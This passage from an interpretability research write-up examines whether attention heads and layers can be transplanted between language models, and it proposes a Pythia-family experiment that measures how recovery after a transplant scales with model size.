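The biggest successes are the least demanding tests of modularity. They involve moving most of a model's weights between closely related models, rearranging layers that make small changes, or training new parts to fit. In models above about 10 billion weights, none of these studies joins the middles of two separately trained language models or moves a single head's weights to another depth without retraining. None tests whether two weight transplants combine predictably in a model with more than 100 billion weights.

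The studies don't cover current frontier models. DeepSeek's models date from early 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are closed, so outside researchers can't transplant parts within them.

### Reasons to expect more or less transfer

One argument for easier transfer is that models trained on similar text may come to represent it more similarly as they improve, so a simple map would be enough to translate between them. Bali and colleagues found stable residual streams, which fit this idea, but only in very small models. Xu and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter model represented concepts most consistently across prompts, but this doesn't show that different models represent them similarly.

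Large models may also have spare capacity, which would reduce the damage from a misplaced part. But this should reduce the damage from random parts too, so higher raw recovery in larger models would not by itself show that their parts are more portable.

Longer training may make transfer harder, since Garcia found that it makes layers less interchangeable. Depth could have the same effect, because a head deep in a large model depends on more earlier layers and feeds more later ones. But moving a head by one layer is a smaller relative change in a 100-layer model than in a 12-layer one, so experiments should compare moves across the same fraction of a model's depth as well as moves of one layer. They should also avoid relying on the last layers, where even models from different developers can be compatible.

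Shared keys and values are mostly a practical obstacle, because an experimenter can copy them along with the head. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* avoids the problem by replacing each query head's output separately, but this moves an activation rather than the head's weights. Expert routing is a more serious problem. The DeepSeek hybrid shows that a router can work with another model's experts if the two models are closely related, but a router would not match the experts of a separately trained model.

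Function will probably survive transplants more often in larger models, if only because these models tolerate more damage. It is much less clear whether transplanting the right part will still work better than transplanting a random one.

### An experiment across one model family

The Pythia models are well suited to measuring the trend. They range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, learned from the same text in the same order, and have published checkpoints from throughout training. Their heads don't share keys and values. The experiment could use the six sizes of 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion weights:

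1. In each model, use one set of texts to choose ten heads whose removal clearly harms a simple function, such as continuing repeated text. Use different texts for every later step.
2. Move each head's four matrices, with its normalization factors folded in, by one layer and then by a twelfth and a quarter of the model's depth.
3. Separately, copy each head from the finished model into an earlier checkpoint, as in *Copying Before Suppression*.
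4. Do the same with at least 20 random heads whose outputs are of similar size, and put each chosen head back in its own place as a check. Train nothing after the move.
5. Score the log-probability of the right token, and measure recovery from the random heads.

For a model with $N$ weights, the score and the trend to estimate are

$$R_N = \frac{\text{transplanted} - \text{random}}{\text{intact} - \text{random}}, \qquad R_N \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10} N .$$

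The slope $\beta$ is the change in recovery for each tenfold increase in size. A positive slope would support the view that large models have more portable parts. If raw recovery rises while $R_N$ stays flat, the larger models are just more tolerant.

The experiment needs several heads per model because results vary between heads. The three recoveries in *Copying Before Suppression* have a standard deviation of about 17 points. With that much scatter and one head for each of the six model sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the slope would be about ±30 points, which is too wide to be useful. Ten heads per size would narrow it to about ±10 points, provided the scatter comes from differences between heads and not between models.

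Repeating the test at several checkpoints would separate the effect of size from that of training. The Pythia models already partly separate depth from size, because the 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the 410-million-parameter one. Comparing OLMo with OLMoE, which has a similar number of active parameters and similar training data, could test the effect of expert routing. Moving heads between separately trained copies of a model would be the most informative addition, but it would require training second copies of the larger models.

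Even a clear trend would have to be extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested. Going from 12 billion weights to DeepSeek's 671 billion is a 56-fold increase, not much less than the 75-fold range of the whole experiment.
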